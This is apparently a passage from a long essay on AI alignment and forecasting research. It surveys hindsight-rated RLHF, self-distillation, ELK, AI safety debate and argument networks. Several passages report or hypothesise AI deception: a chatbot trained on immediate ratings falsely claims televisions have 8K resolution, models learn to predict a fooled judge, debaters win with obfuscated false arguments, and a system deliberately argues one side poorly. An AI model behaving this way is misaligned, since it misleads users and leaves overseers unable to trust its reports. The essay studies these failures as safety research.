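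Turtel and colleagues met a similar problem with a popular training method that compares several answers to the same question and divides each answer's advantage by the spread of the scores. With only two answers, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference. Under this method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. But without the division, the model sometimes began producing Chinese or gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for unreadable answers.

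Three of the five researchers worked at Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software generated the extra questions. A later study, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), comes entirely from the company. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions, using a separate language model to read later news and decide what had happened. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model about seven times larger scored 0.211. The forecasts were for events a few days to several weeks ahead.

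Both studies used questions that had already resolved, so they depended on keeping later information out of what the model read. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids some of this risk by training on a live stream of questions and filling in the rewards as the answers arrive. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) returns to resolved questions but lets the model search for its own evidence, so the model is also rewarded for good research. Its small model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, where lower is better, just ahead of the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. The margin is tiny, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50% every time, so beating a strong model doesn't necessarily mean predicting well. These scores can't be compared with scores from other sets of questions.

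### Ratings given after the consequences

A forecast rarely changes the event it predicts, but advice changes what people do and can also change what they expect. Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare or rate answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess, so training may reward it for making her too hopeful.

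In their alternative, a language model simulates what the user does next and the outcome, and the rater sees both before judging. They tested this on invented conversations about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping conversations, the chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer could not. During training, language models played the customer and the rater, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for each setting.

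The researchers also measured how well each customer did. A purchase without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so spending $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, the ratings rose but the customers' scores fell below zero. In one conversation, the resulting chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth.

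Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the two kinds of chatbot in ten shopping scenarios:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The participants were about equally pleased with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings would have shown almost none of the difference.

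Liang and colleagues argue that the method helps even when the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so misleading the customer brings no advantage. This is a good reason to expect less deception, but it doesn't make the labels correct. If the simulator contains no information about a fault that ruins a certain television after two years, it will simulate happy owners, and the chatbot will learn to recommend that television. This problem didn't arise in the shop, where the decisive fact was in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated chains of causes over longer periods.

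### Copying a teacher that knows more

Instead of scoring an agent's attempts, a training program can show it what a better-informed agent would do. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a recent method of this kind, *on-policy self-distillation*, which developers use to improve mathematical reasoning. A single language model plays both student and teacher. As the student, it receives a problem and writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As the teacher, it receives the same problem with a correct solution attached. The teacher writes nothing, but at each point in the student's text it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

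This gives the student a correction at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that also trains the teacher. In the study that introduced self-distillation, a small model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 36.7% to a peak of 43.9% and was 41.1% when training ended. Robert and Qader warn against drawing strong conclusions from such figures. The competition has thirty problems, so each is worth over three percentage points, and repeated runs of the same model can differ by fifteen points.

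All of this assumes that the student can learn to do what the teacher does, which isn't always possible. Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The teacher knows which door it is and opens it. The student doesn't know, but it can pay 1 to look through a keyhole first. It should look, because it would then earn 9 every time. But the teacher has no need to look, so its demonstrations never include looking. They open each door half the time, so the best copy of them picks a door at random and earns 5 on average.

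Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the general result. If r is the teacher's extra information and q gives the teacher's probabilities for each action, the student that matches the teacher best uses

p(action) = E[q(action, given r)],

where the average covers everything r might be, given what the student can see. Some mismatch always remains, and it equals the amount of information that the teacher's action reveals about r. With the two doors this is one bit, and further training can't reduce it. Averaging does no damage when the student is estimating values instead of copying acts, because it would then put each door at 5 and the keyhole at 9.

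Copying a teacher can fail even when the student needs no hidden information. In an example based on a proof in *PAST* (2026), the task is to write ten binary digits that are all the same. A student can always succeed by repeating its first digit, but one that writes at random succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees this random student's finished attempt and recommends its last digit at every position, so the teacher would always succeed if it wrote the answer itself. The student hasn't yet written its last digit when it chooses each digit, so the recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given what it knows. Copying the average recommendation therefore leaves the student writing at random.

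The student's task is easier in mathematics, because the problem determines the solution. The teacher has no facts that the student couldn't work out with enough computation, so the teacher's advantage should shrink as the student improves. Hossain and colleagues tested this by cutting off attempts that had ended in a wrong answer and having the model continue from there, with and without the solution. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, recovered in 77% of cases with the solution and 37% without it. A model with 4 billion parameters recovered in 67% and 50% of cases, respectively. On attempts that had ended correctly, having the solution made little difference to either model.

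They therefore proposed applying the teacher's corrections only to attempts that reached a correct final answer. This raised average competition scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points in three sizes of model. The standard method raised them by 3.05 points for the smallest model and 0.14 for the largest, which had 8 billion parameters.

Language models also pass up the keyhole. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check". A model used 182.5 of them per answer when it worked unaided and 8.8 when it had the full solution in front of it. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind:

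| Training | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 54.79 |
| Answers written unaided | 51.04 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.21 |

Every training answer was correct, so errors in the labels can't explain the collapse. The model had learned to write as if checking were unnecessary. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports a milder case. Three kinds of help for the teacher produced students that scored 56%, 56% and 63% on AIME 2025, compared with a baseline of 66%.

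### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A student that imitates a better-informed teacher may also treat its own guesses as evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The trader's records show every purchase, sale and profit, but not what the trader knew. A model trained on these records learns, correctly, that a profit follows when the trader buys. If the model then imitates the trader, it buys or sells at random but still predicts a profit. The paper takes this analysis from earlier work by Pedro Ortega and co-authors, who called such errors *auto-suggestive delusions*.

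Suppose a player in the two-door example may bet on a door after walking up to it but before opening it, winning 5 if the prize is there and losing 10 if it isn't. The teacher always bets and always wins, so in its records the prize is behind the left door every time the teacher walks left. When the student walks left at random, the chance is only 50%. A student that treats its own choice of door as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the teacher's, will bet every time and lose 2.50 per bet on average.

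Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models do something similar when they are unsure who wrote a research paper, guess "Maxwell", and continue as though they had known. More records of the teacher wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the teacher as well as anyone could without seeing the hidden facts. The remedy is to retrain the model on the results of its own actions. Its records will then show that half of its walks end at an empty door, so they will no longer support the bet.

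Retraining also corrects a related mistake about future choices, which the same researchers illustrate with a card game. A player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win one time in four and a first heart one time in two, so two thirds of the winners began with a heart. A model trained to copy these winners will also begin with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would win every game it began with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds on both later turns. If it retrains on its own winning games, the odds of a first diamond double each round, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1, 4:1 and so on.

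### Predicting what people will later consider best

A 2026 EA Forum post proposes building an AI agent around a question-answering model, which would read a description of the situation and of its operator's values and say which action is best. The author is worried about *reward hacking*, in which an agent trained to maximise a reward raises the measured reward without doing what people wanted. Because the model's training data would come largely from people, the author expects it to predict what people will consider best in hindsight. The data would also include questions that could only be answered later, such as what the temperature would be in four months. The post reports no experiments, and the author says the plan depends on two learning techniques that nobody has yet published in a reliable form.

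The example of the two doors shows a problem with the phrase "best in hindsight". Once people know which door hid the prize, they will say that opening that door was the best action. So the answer most likely to match theirs is "left" or "right", never "look through the keyhole".

Elsewhere in the post, the author suggests a more careful question, which defines the best action as the one with the highest expected value, given what the model would know if it spent the available time thinking. By this definition, the agent should look through the keyhole, but the answer is close to the conduct verdict rather than a judgement made in hindsight. Anyone labelling past decisions would therefore have to ignore what they had learned since, and say "you should have looked" even when the agent opened a door at random and found the prize.

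The agent might also mistake its guesses for knowledge. If it answers "go left" on Monday, and Tuesday's question includes a record of that answer, a model trained on advice from well-informed people may treat the record as evidence that going left was correct. The proposal offers some protection because it would keep adding the agent's own experience to the training data, much as Douglas and colleagues recommend. This works only if the data include the agent's failures along with their real results.

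The author recognises that an action could also wrongly persuade the operator that it had been the best one. As a defence, the author suggests training the model on examples in which it passes up such actions, and having several earlier versions of the model and a human reviewer approve each new example. Liang and colleagues could protect their labels more simply, by withholding the conversation from the simulator, but an operator who lives with the agent's actions cannot be shielded from their influence in this way.

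### From weeks to centuries

The outcome-trained forecasters learned from short-range questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes machine-written training questions that resolved within three to seven days, and a test on markets that opened on or after 31 August 2026. An impartial altruist wants estimates that cover centuries, and nobody can wait that long to check them. She has to decide how far a good record on short-range questions is evidence of accuracy on long-range ones.

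The record may be of very little use for estimating how fast skill fades. A forecaster's advantage over guesswork might halve every five years, or every fifty. After four weeks, she would keep 98.9% of it in the first case and 99.9% in the second, a difference that would be very hard to detect. After a century, she would keep about a millionth of it in the first case and a quarter in the second.

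Data on longer forecasts are scarce. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the range grew on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. Skill on shorter-range questions was therefore some guide to skill on questions up to 25 years ahead.

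The study deliberately covered things that seldom change, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance. It also concerned events that anyone can recognise, such as a country acquiring a nuclear weapon. V* for a far-reaching action depends on how the whole future would differ if the agent acted otherwise, so a forecaster could be right about every such event without knowing whether the action had made things better.

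DiGiovanni and Dickens draw opposite conclusions from records of this kind. DiGiovanni says that people can learn about the far future from success in geopolitical forecasting only if they have a view about how much of that skill transfers. He thinks this view should itself be highly indeterminate, because nobody has direct evidence that good forecasters are calibrated about the far future. Altruists would also have to model unprecedented processes, such as the effects of their actions on a civilisation that already has superintelligent AI.

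Dickens replies by applying the same argument to different dates. Forecasters have done well on events up to 2025, but nobody yet has direct evidence that they are calibrated about 2027. If that made their skill indeterminate, no track record could ever support a forecast. He adds that seemingly arbitrary modelling choices can also change a geopolitical forecast enough to change a decision, yet forecasters still give precise probabilities and do well.

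His substitution defeats the demand for direct evidence, but the two cases aren't equally strong. People have had many chances to check whether forecasters' skill carries over from one year to the next. Nobody has ever checked whether it carries over from five years to a thousand. Dickens accepts that the evidence is weaker for the far future. But he needs it to be strong enough to show which of two actions is better, and existing records don't establish that it is.

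*The Learning Trap*, submitted to the 2026 competition, presses DiGiovanni on the same issue. It argues that poor short-range forecasts would have strengthened the case for unawareness, so good ones should weaken it. It asks what he could see tomorrow that would convince him that people can know the long-term consequences of their actions. The principle is sound, since an observation supports a view only if its absence would have weakened that view at least slightly. But the effect may be very small, for example if forecasting skill halved with every five years of range.

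### The Learning Trap simulation

The essay itself argues that acting is how people become aware of what they have overlooked. Its first model has ten possible interventions, whose true values come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safe option worth 0. Over 500 steps, an agent chooses one option at a time and gets a noisy reading of its value. The essay compares several agents, averaged over 300 runs:

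| Agent | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Uses precise probabilities | 661 |
| Has imprecise probabilities and picks at random among options not clearly worse than another | 670 |
| Has imprecise probabilities and acts only if even its lowest estimate is above zero | 0 |
| Picks an intervention at random every time | Near 0 |

An agent that knew all ten values from the start would average about 770. The cautious agent never acted in any run. With the essay's settings, its estimates for an intervention initially range from −1.5 to +1.5. That 3-unit range would narrow to 2.4 after one trial and 0.5 after twenty, but the agent never tries the intervention because its lowest estimate is below zero. The agent that picked freely had the same imprecise beliefs and did as well as the precise one, so the losses came from the rule that kept the cautious agent from acting, not from the imprecision.

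However, the model assumes what DiGiovanni disputes, that each trial gives information about the intervention's entire value. In a second model, without feedback, an agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values, using a best guess unrelated to the truth. Over 200,000 trials, choosing by best guess and choosing by coin toss both produced an average value of +0.001. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni's argument is correct in this setting.

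In the third model, a familiar activity yields 1 per step. An unfamiliar one yields 2 per step with probability p and otherwise does 50 units of harm, once. A single visit reveals which kind it is, and the agent can then stay or go home. Over T steps, exploring gains T if the activity is good and loses 51 if it is bad, counting the step's income she gave up. Exploring is therefore better on average when p exceeds

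51/(T + 51).

The threshold is 0.84 for 10 steps, 0.34 for 100 and 0.09 for 500. An agent who can say only that p lies between 0.15 and 0.90 should explore if she has 500 steps, because exploring is better at every value in that range. DiGiovanni's own standard supports this choice without requiring her to pick a precise value for p.

Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the entire essay, including the argument, simulations and code. The entrant chose this line of criticism from several the model suggested, directed the work, read the essay and code, and reproduced the results. The entrant disclosed this in a note and published the code. Readers can check the thresholds in the third model with a line of algebra.

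DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default, since his argument gives no impartial reason to prefer doing nothing either. The entrant accepted the correction but still thought that the evidence gained by acting is a reason to act.

He also distinguished becoming aware of new considerations from becoming aware of all those that could change an action's sign. The third model depends on the second kind of awareness, because the agent learns everything about the unfamiliar activity in one visit. Real exploration might reveal one hidden harm and leave a larger one undiscovered.

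DiGiovanni's last objection is that nobody knows how much time is left to use what the agent learns by exploring. If T could be anything from 50 to 500, exploring at p = 0.15 loses about 36 units over the shortest horizon and gains about 32 over the longest, so the agent can't compare the two policies. Uncertainty about the harm has a similar effect. If the harm could be 100 units instead of 50, the threshold for 500 steps rises from 0.09 to 0.17, and 0.17 falls inside her range.

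## Training toward verdicts that never arrive

Even a hindsight label needs a judge who has seen more of the consequences than the agent had. No such judge exists yet for the total effects of an act over centuries, and perhaps none ever will. An agent can still learn from judges who know less than the observer, or it can guess what the observer would say. Religious believers have long made such guesses, and psychologists have studied how.

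### How believers estimate God's views

Nicholas Epley, Benjamin Converse and colleagues (2009) report seven studies in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*. In the first four, which included some nationally representative samples, people's own views on social and ethical issues correlated more strongly with the views they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people.

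This correlation could arise because believers learn God's views and then adopt them. The fifth and sixth studies therefore changed people's own views experimentally. Their estimates of God's views shifted in the same direction, while their estimates of other people's views did so less consistently. In the seventh study, brain activity was similar when people thought about their own beliefs and about God's, but different when they thought about another person's.

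None of this measures accuracy, because nobody can check God's opinion. The pattern isn't necessarily irrational either. A believer who thinks God is never wrong can't consistently hold one view and attribute the opposite view to God, though she can disagree with her neighbours. If a good argument changes her mind about a policy, she should conclude that God sees it the same way. Similarly, if an agent's opinions are consistent, her expectation of a perfect reasoner's verdict equals her own estimate.

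A verdict that a person derives from her own opinion can't correct that opinion. University of Chicago's *Study*, a press statement about the research, quotes the researchers' comparison with a compass, which points north whichever way its owner is facing. Inferences about God's beliefs, by contrast, may just send people further in the direction they have already chosen. The researchers allow that these inferences might still guide people who are unsure of their own beliefs.

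Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, asked American Christians to rate their own politics, and the politics of Jesus if he were alive today, from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative). They divided the sample into 213 liberals and 261 conservatives:

| Average rating | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views | 20.75 | 77.09 | 56.34 |
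| Views attributed to Jesus | 26.98 | 72.82 | 45.84 |

The correlation between the two ratings was 0.70 overall, 0.76 among people who identified strongly with their Christianity, and 0.55 among the rest. So the people with the most reason to care about the verdict placed it closest to their own position.

These figures show an error even though nobody knows the right answer. If a contemporary Jesus would hold a single position on the scale, at least one group's average must miss it by about 23 points or more, which is half the 45.84-point gap between the two averages. The survey can't show which group that is, and both could be badly wrong.

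The participants did distinguish Jesus's views from their own. Liberals said he would be more conservative than they were about abortion and gay marriage, and conservatives said he would be more liberal than they were about taxing the rich and helping illegal immigrants. Each group also thought Jesus would go further than it did on its own favoured issues. Believers evidently use some outside information, such as scripture, but not enough to make the two groups agree about his views. Ross and colleagues think that people adjust their picture of Jesus to reduce the discomfort of disagreeing with him. A survey can't easily separate that explanation from a more social one, that liberal and conservative congregations teach different things.

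### A predictor that consults a person

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano proposes a way to get judgements that improve on the agent's current opinion. He assumes a very powerful program that can predict the next entry in a log of past observations. He wants to use it to build a machine that can answer any question, including "What should the machine do?"

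He first defines the answer he is looking for. Imagine that a person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. She can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. She can also put any question to a black box, J, and get an immediate reply. Her final answer depends on both the question and the box, so we can write it as R(Q, J). The box reflects her *considered judgement* if, for every question,

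J(Q) = R(Q, J).

In other words, the box already gives the answers she would reach after several days of using it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such box exists, provided its answers can be random.

Chess shows why her considered judgement might be much better than her ordinary judgement. If she wants to know whether White can win from a position, she can list White's moves and ask the box about each resulting position. If the box is right about those, she will be right about the original. The box's answers come from the same procedure applied one move later, and so on until checkmate, which she can recognise without help. Even a poor player could therefore give perfect answers, as long as she handled drawn and repeating games carefully.

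No such box is available, so Christiano trains the predictor to act as one. When a question arrives, the program asks the predictor what answer would follow that question in the log, and replies with it. In 99% of cases it does nothing more. In the remaining 1%, chosen at random, it also carries out a training step:

1. The program draws a training question.
2. The person spends a few days answering it and consults the predictor as often as she likes.
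3. The program adds the question and her answer to the log.

If the predictor is perfect, its answer to any question is what she would write after using the predictor, which is how her considered judgement is defined. She would spend time on about ten out of a thousand questions. Each time, she can build on earlier work, because the predictor can now give answers that once took her days.

Christiano explains that the first version of the scheme fails because it drew the training questions completely at random, and almost every random string of characters is gibberish. If only 10 in a million make sense, a predictor could get all 10 wrong and still be right 99.999% of the time. The person might also behave oddly, since anyone who tosses 100,000 coins and gets a sensible question about science has reason to suspect a trick.

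His second version trains the predictor on the kinds of question it has to answer. Each log entry now begins with a 0 or a 1. Entries that begin with 0 contain a training question and the person's answer. Entries that begin with 1 contain only a question that someone recently asked the predictor, which may be one the person asked while she was working. The program adds each kind with equal probability. The predictor learns from the second kind which questions tend to come up, so the program can use it to generate realistic training questions.

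Rare mistakes would still be hard to catch. If the predictor gives a seriously wrong answer to one question in a thousand, and training covers a random 1% of similar questions, then on average the predictor will answer about 100,000 questions before the person works on one that it gets wrong. By then the machine will have acted on roughly a hundred wrong answers.

Christiano also has doubts about the definition. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be no better than her first reaction, because she wouldn't know which questions to ask. He thinks adults may be past some threshold, since they know to ask how to approach a problem and what they might have overlooked. He can't prove this, and a wiser being might see the same limitation in us.

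An answer could also survive because it is persuasive. Suppose the person is asked "What is the best plan?", puts the same question to the predictor, and keeps its plan if it looks better than hers. A bad plan that always looked better would survive every round. In Christiano's extreme case, an answer spreads like a virus because anyone who reads it repeats it, whatever she was asked. He considers this unlikely, but he worries about milder versions spreading through a network of related questions.

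He compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where success depends on whether checking removes more errors than it adds. Suppose, for simplicity, that each round of consultation halves the error in the predictor's answers but adds one unit of error from the person. An error of 8 falls to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75, and approaches 2. If each round instead increased the existing error by half, the error would grow without limit.

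Training produces a predictor of the verdict one particular person would reach with a great deal of help from herself. This comes close to the full-reasoning verdict if her methods are good enough. The farmer would surely ask what she had overlooked and end up sorting her notebook by rainfall, but she still wouldn't know whether a frost was coming. Christiano accepts this limit, and gives the example that nobody's considered judgement can supply the exact mass of Mars without the relevant measurements. If the machine needs a fact, he says, the right answer to "What should I do?" may be to run an experiment. The scheme also assumes that her considered judgement has authority over her, which critics of appeals to fully informed selves would dispute.

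### Quick judgements and slow ones

A few days of a person's time is expensive, even for 1% of questions. In 2018, Owain Evans and colleagues tried a cheaper approach in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They asked people to judge political claims and rough numerical estimates after different amounts of time. They hoped that many quick judgements and fewer slow ones would be enough to train a program to predict what people would say after thinking for longer.

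The results were modest, partly because real differences between people's judgements were hard to tell from noise in the data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the idea would work with better data or with the far stronger language models developed since. A program of this kind is also limited to predicting what people would say after the longest period of thought in the data, which in this case was a matter of minutes. To predict the result of ten years' thought, it would have to extrapolate without any examples.

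Later work focused more on dividing a question among several helpers than on giving one person more time. Also in 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested *iterated amplification*, a descendant of the considered-judgement scheme. A model learned to answer hard questions by combining its own answers to easier ones, and the training never supplied correct answers to the hard ones. The method worked on several algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The experiments replaced the person with a simple procedure for dividing each puzzle into parts, but for most questions about what an agent should do, nobody has such a procedure.

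### Two models that fit the same labels

Christiano's scheme deliberately trains a program to predict what a person would say. People would often prefer one that reports what is true, particularly when it has information they lack. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), ARC described the difficulty of training such a program.

ARC's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera, but a thief could fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The system predicts events in the vault so well that it presumably has some internal representation of whether the diamond is there. To get at this representation, the owners train the system to answer questions, and they label its answers according to what they can see. The training might produce a model that answers from the representation, or one that predicts what the owners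 would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

The same thing can happen with estimates of V*. Suppose an AI system has learned from surveys what people eat when they give up beef. Its developers train it to estimate how many days in factory farms a campaign against beef would prevent. A human judge supplies the labels, but she counts only cattle. The figures here are invented:

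| Campaign | Cattle days prevented | Chicken days added | V* | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, where people switch to beans | 400 | 0 | +400 | +400 |
| Second, where people switch to lentils | 700 | 0 | +700 | +700 |
| Third, where people switch to chicken | 1,000 | 1,500 | −500 | +1,000 |

Only the first two campaigns are in the training data. One possible model subtracts chicken days from cattle days. Another predicts the judge by counting only cattle days. Both match every label, so no test on these data can tell them apart. Their predictions for the third campaign differ by 1,500 days, and the model that predicts the judge gets the sign wrong.

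Adding the third campaign to the training data would make the problem worse, because the judge would label it +1,000. The truthful model would then have a squared error of 1,500², or 2.25 million, on it, and the other model would have none. More labels from the same judge push the system away from the truth wherever the judge is mistaken.

A better judge would count the chickens, which would fix this error. But the system could still learn to predict that judge, and it would then be wrong whenever she overlooked something else. A hindsight label, given after the judge learned what had happened to the chickens, would also expose the difference. There will be no such label for effects that nobody ever traces.

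The truthful model in the table has an extra term, so training that favours simpler models would not favour it. More generally, a truthful model has to translate whatever representations the system uses into terms that people understand. A model that predicts the judge needs an account of how people form beliefs, which a capable system may already have. For each of many training strategies, ARC looked for a plausible way it could still produce the model that predicts the judge. It did not find a strategy that avoided this in every case.

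So when a system learns only from a limited judge, the labels don't determine whether it is predicting that judge's verdict or the omniscient observer's. The difference doesn't matter when the judge is right, which is why the remaining proposals are meant to make the judge right more often.

### Debate before a limited judge

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that telling the truth would be the best strategy.

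Their main theoretical result uses complexity classes, which group problems by difficulty. A judge with a reasonable amount of computing time can solve the problems in the class P by herself. If one adviser, even an untrusted one, can show her a proof, she can settle the problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check. If two opponents can answer each other over many turns and both play perfectly, she can settle the problems in PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and experts believe it is much larger than NP.

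A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose White claims to have a forced win in 20 moves, counting both sides' moves, and each player has 30 options at every turn. There are 30²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, so the judge can't check them all. But she can let one debater choose White's moves and the other choose Black's, then check only the 20 moves they play. If White has a forced win, the first debater can reach it against any defence, and if not, the second debater can prevent it.

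Perfect play matters a great deal here because the debaters have to find the right moves among all those sequences. Debate lets a weak judge use the computation of stronger systems, but it doesn't extend what those systems can compute. If neither debater can calculate a hard-core bit, for example, neither can tell the judge anything useful about it.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels to support rival answers, one of which was correct, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

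Later experiments used language. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories in front of judges who hadn't read them. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2024 with language models as the debaters:

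| Judge | Without debate or story | After a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 88% |

In these experiments the judges mainly lacked facts, and the debaters could supply them by quoting the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in 2024, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate did better than a single adviser throughout. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where everyone had the same information. The mixed results are less encouraging for using debate to approach the full-reasoning verdict, where the judge already has the evidence and lacks only the reasoning.

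All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. They could not measure it for V*, so they would have to trust that a method that worked on stories also works on questions about the far future.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win, which they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The debater argues for a false claim in so many steps that nobody can tell which step is wrong, although at least one must be.

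Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. In fact the number is the product of two large primes, so exactly one of her 1,000 claims is false. Her opponent knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but he can't find its factors. If he has to identify the false claim to win, he can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. In this example he could show the judge the test instead, but less tidy questions may have no such shortcut.

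*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the opponent's task. A *prover* breaks the main claim into smaller claims. An *estimator* gives each a probability, without having to say which are false. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The prover breaks down that smaller claim the same way, and the debate continues until it reaches a question simple enough for the judge to answer.

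In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't improve on these estimates because she doesn't know which range contains the factor. The estimator doesn't know either, but he expects one of the 1,000 steps to fail, and all of them must be correct, so the argument gives little support to the claim that the number is prime. Similarly, a trader in a logical inductor can profit from a wrong price only if it can work out whether the price is too high or too low.

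The guarantee is that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the opponent has. It depends on a *stability* assumption, roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the main claim. The argument about prime numbers isn't stable, because a 0.1% doubt about each step ruins it. An argument that adds up many modest pieces of evidence may well be stable, just as a few miscounted ballots usually don't change the result of a majority vote. An honest prover has to find a stable argument, and some true claims may not have one that anyone can find. The result also assumes that the judge answers the simplest questions correctly and that training leads the debaters to play well.

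An agent trained by debate learns to predict what a limited judge would conclude after hearing the best available case on each side. If honest arguments usually win, that conclusion should be closer to the full-reasoning verdict than the judge's unaided opinion would be. Debate does less to answer DiGiovanni, who thinks people can already see important considerations on both sides of far-reaching choices but have no principled way to weigh them. Two skilled debaters could present those considerations much more clearly, but the judge would still have to decide how much each one counts.

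### Networks of small arguments

In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, Tor Økland Barstad proposes that the judges consider one small step at a time. He imagines a very capable AI system that lays out its whole case for a claim as a network, where each node contains an assumption or a single step of reasoning. A reviewer decides whether she accepts the assumption, or whether the conclusion of the step follows. Barstad would prefer that she not know what the larger argument is about.

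People wouldn't have to review most of the nodes. Other programs would predict how various reviewers would respond, and a scoring function would combine the predictions. It could give extra weight to people who are hard to fool. If 1% of them rejected a step, when fewer than 0.1% normally would, that would be a warning even if almost everyone else accepted it. The function could also penalise long chains of reasoning, because if each of 100 independent steps has a 99% chance of being correct, there is only about a 37% chance that all of them are.

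Barstad contrasts this with debate, in which the judge follows a conversation that covers only part of the argument. In an argument network, nobody needs to keep the whole case in mind. He quotes a warning from Irving and colleagues that debate isn't working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. This is a practical version of West's worry about estimates that keep changing, and experimenters can check for it by asking the judge's opinion after each statement.

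The central safeguard is a test for what Barstad calls *wiggle room*. The developers ask the system to build the highest-scoring network it can in favour of a claim, and then the highest-scoring one it can against it. If both score well, the scoring function has given a high score to at least one bad argument, and the developers can tell this without knowing whether the claim is true. In the survey of Christians, two groups gave incompatible accounts of the same person's views, which likewise showed that at least one account was wrong.

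A scoring function could pass the test for a bad reason, such as always favouring one conclusion. Barstad would therefore restrict how people write these functions. He suggests a small set of approved templates for arguments, limits on code length, and a fixed list of queries that the programs may run on each node. A program that scores individual nodes wouldn't have access to the whole network. He expects that strict rules may confine the method to fields with precise terms, such as mathematics and computer science, which would exclude most questions about what to do.

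The post reports no experiments and is about hypothetical systems with superhuman abilities. Barstad assumes that such a system would try equally hard to argue for both sides, and leaves open how to ensure this. A system that deliberately argued one side poorly would make the scoring function look safer than it is. He points out that developers could test the predictions of reviewers' answers by asking real reviewers, but might hesitate to show people text written by a system that could be trying to manipulate them.

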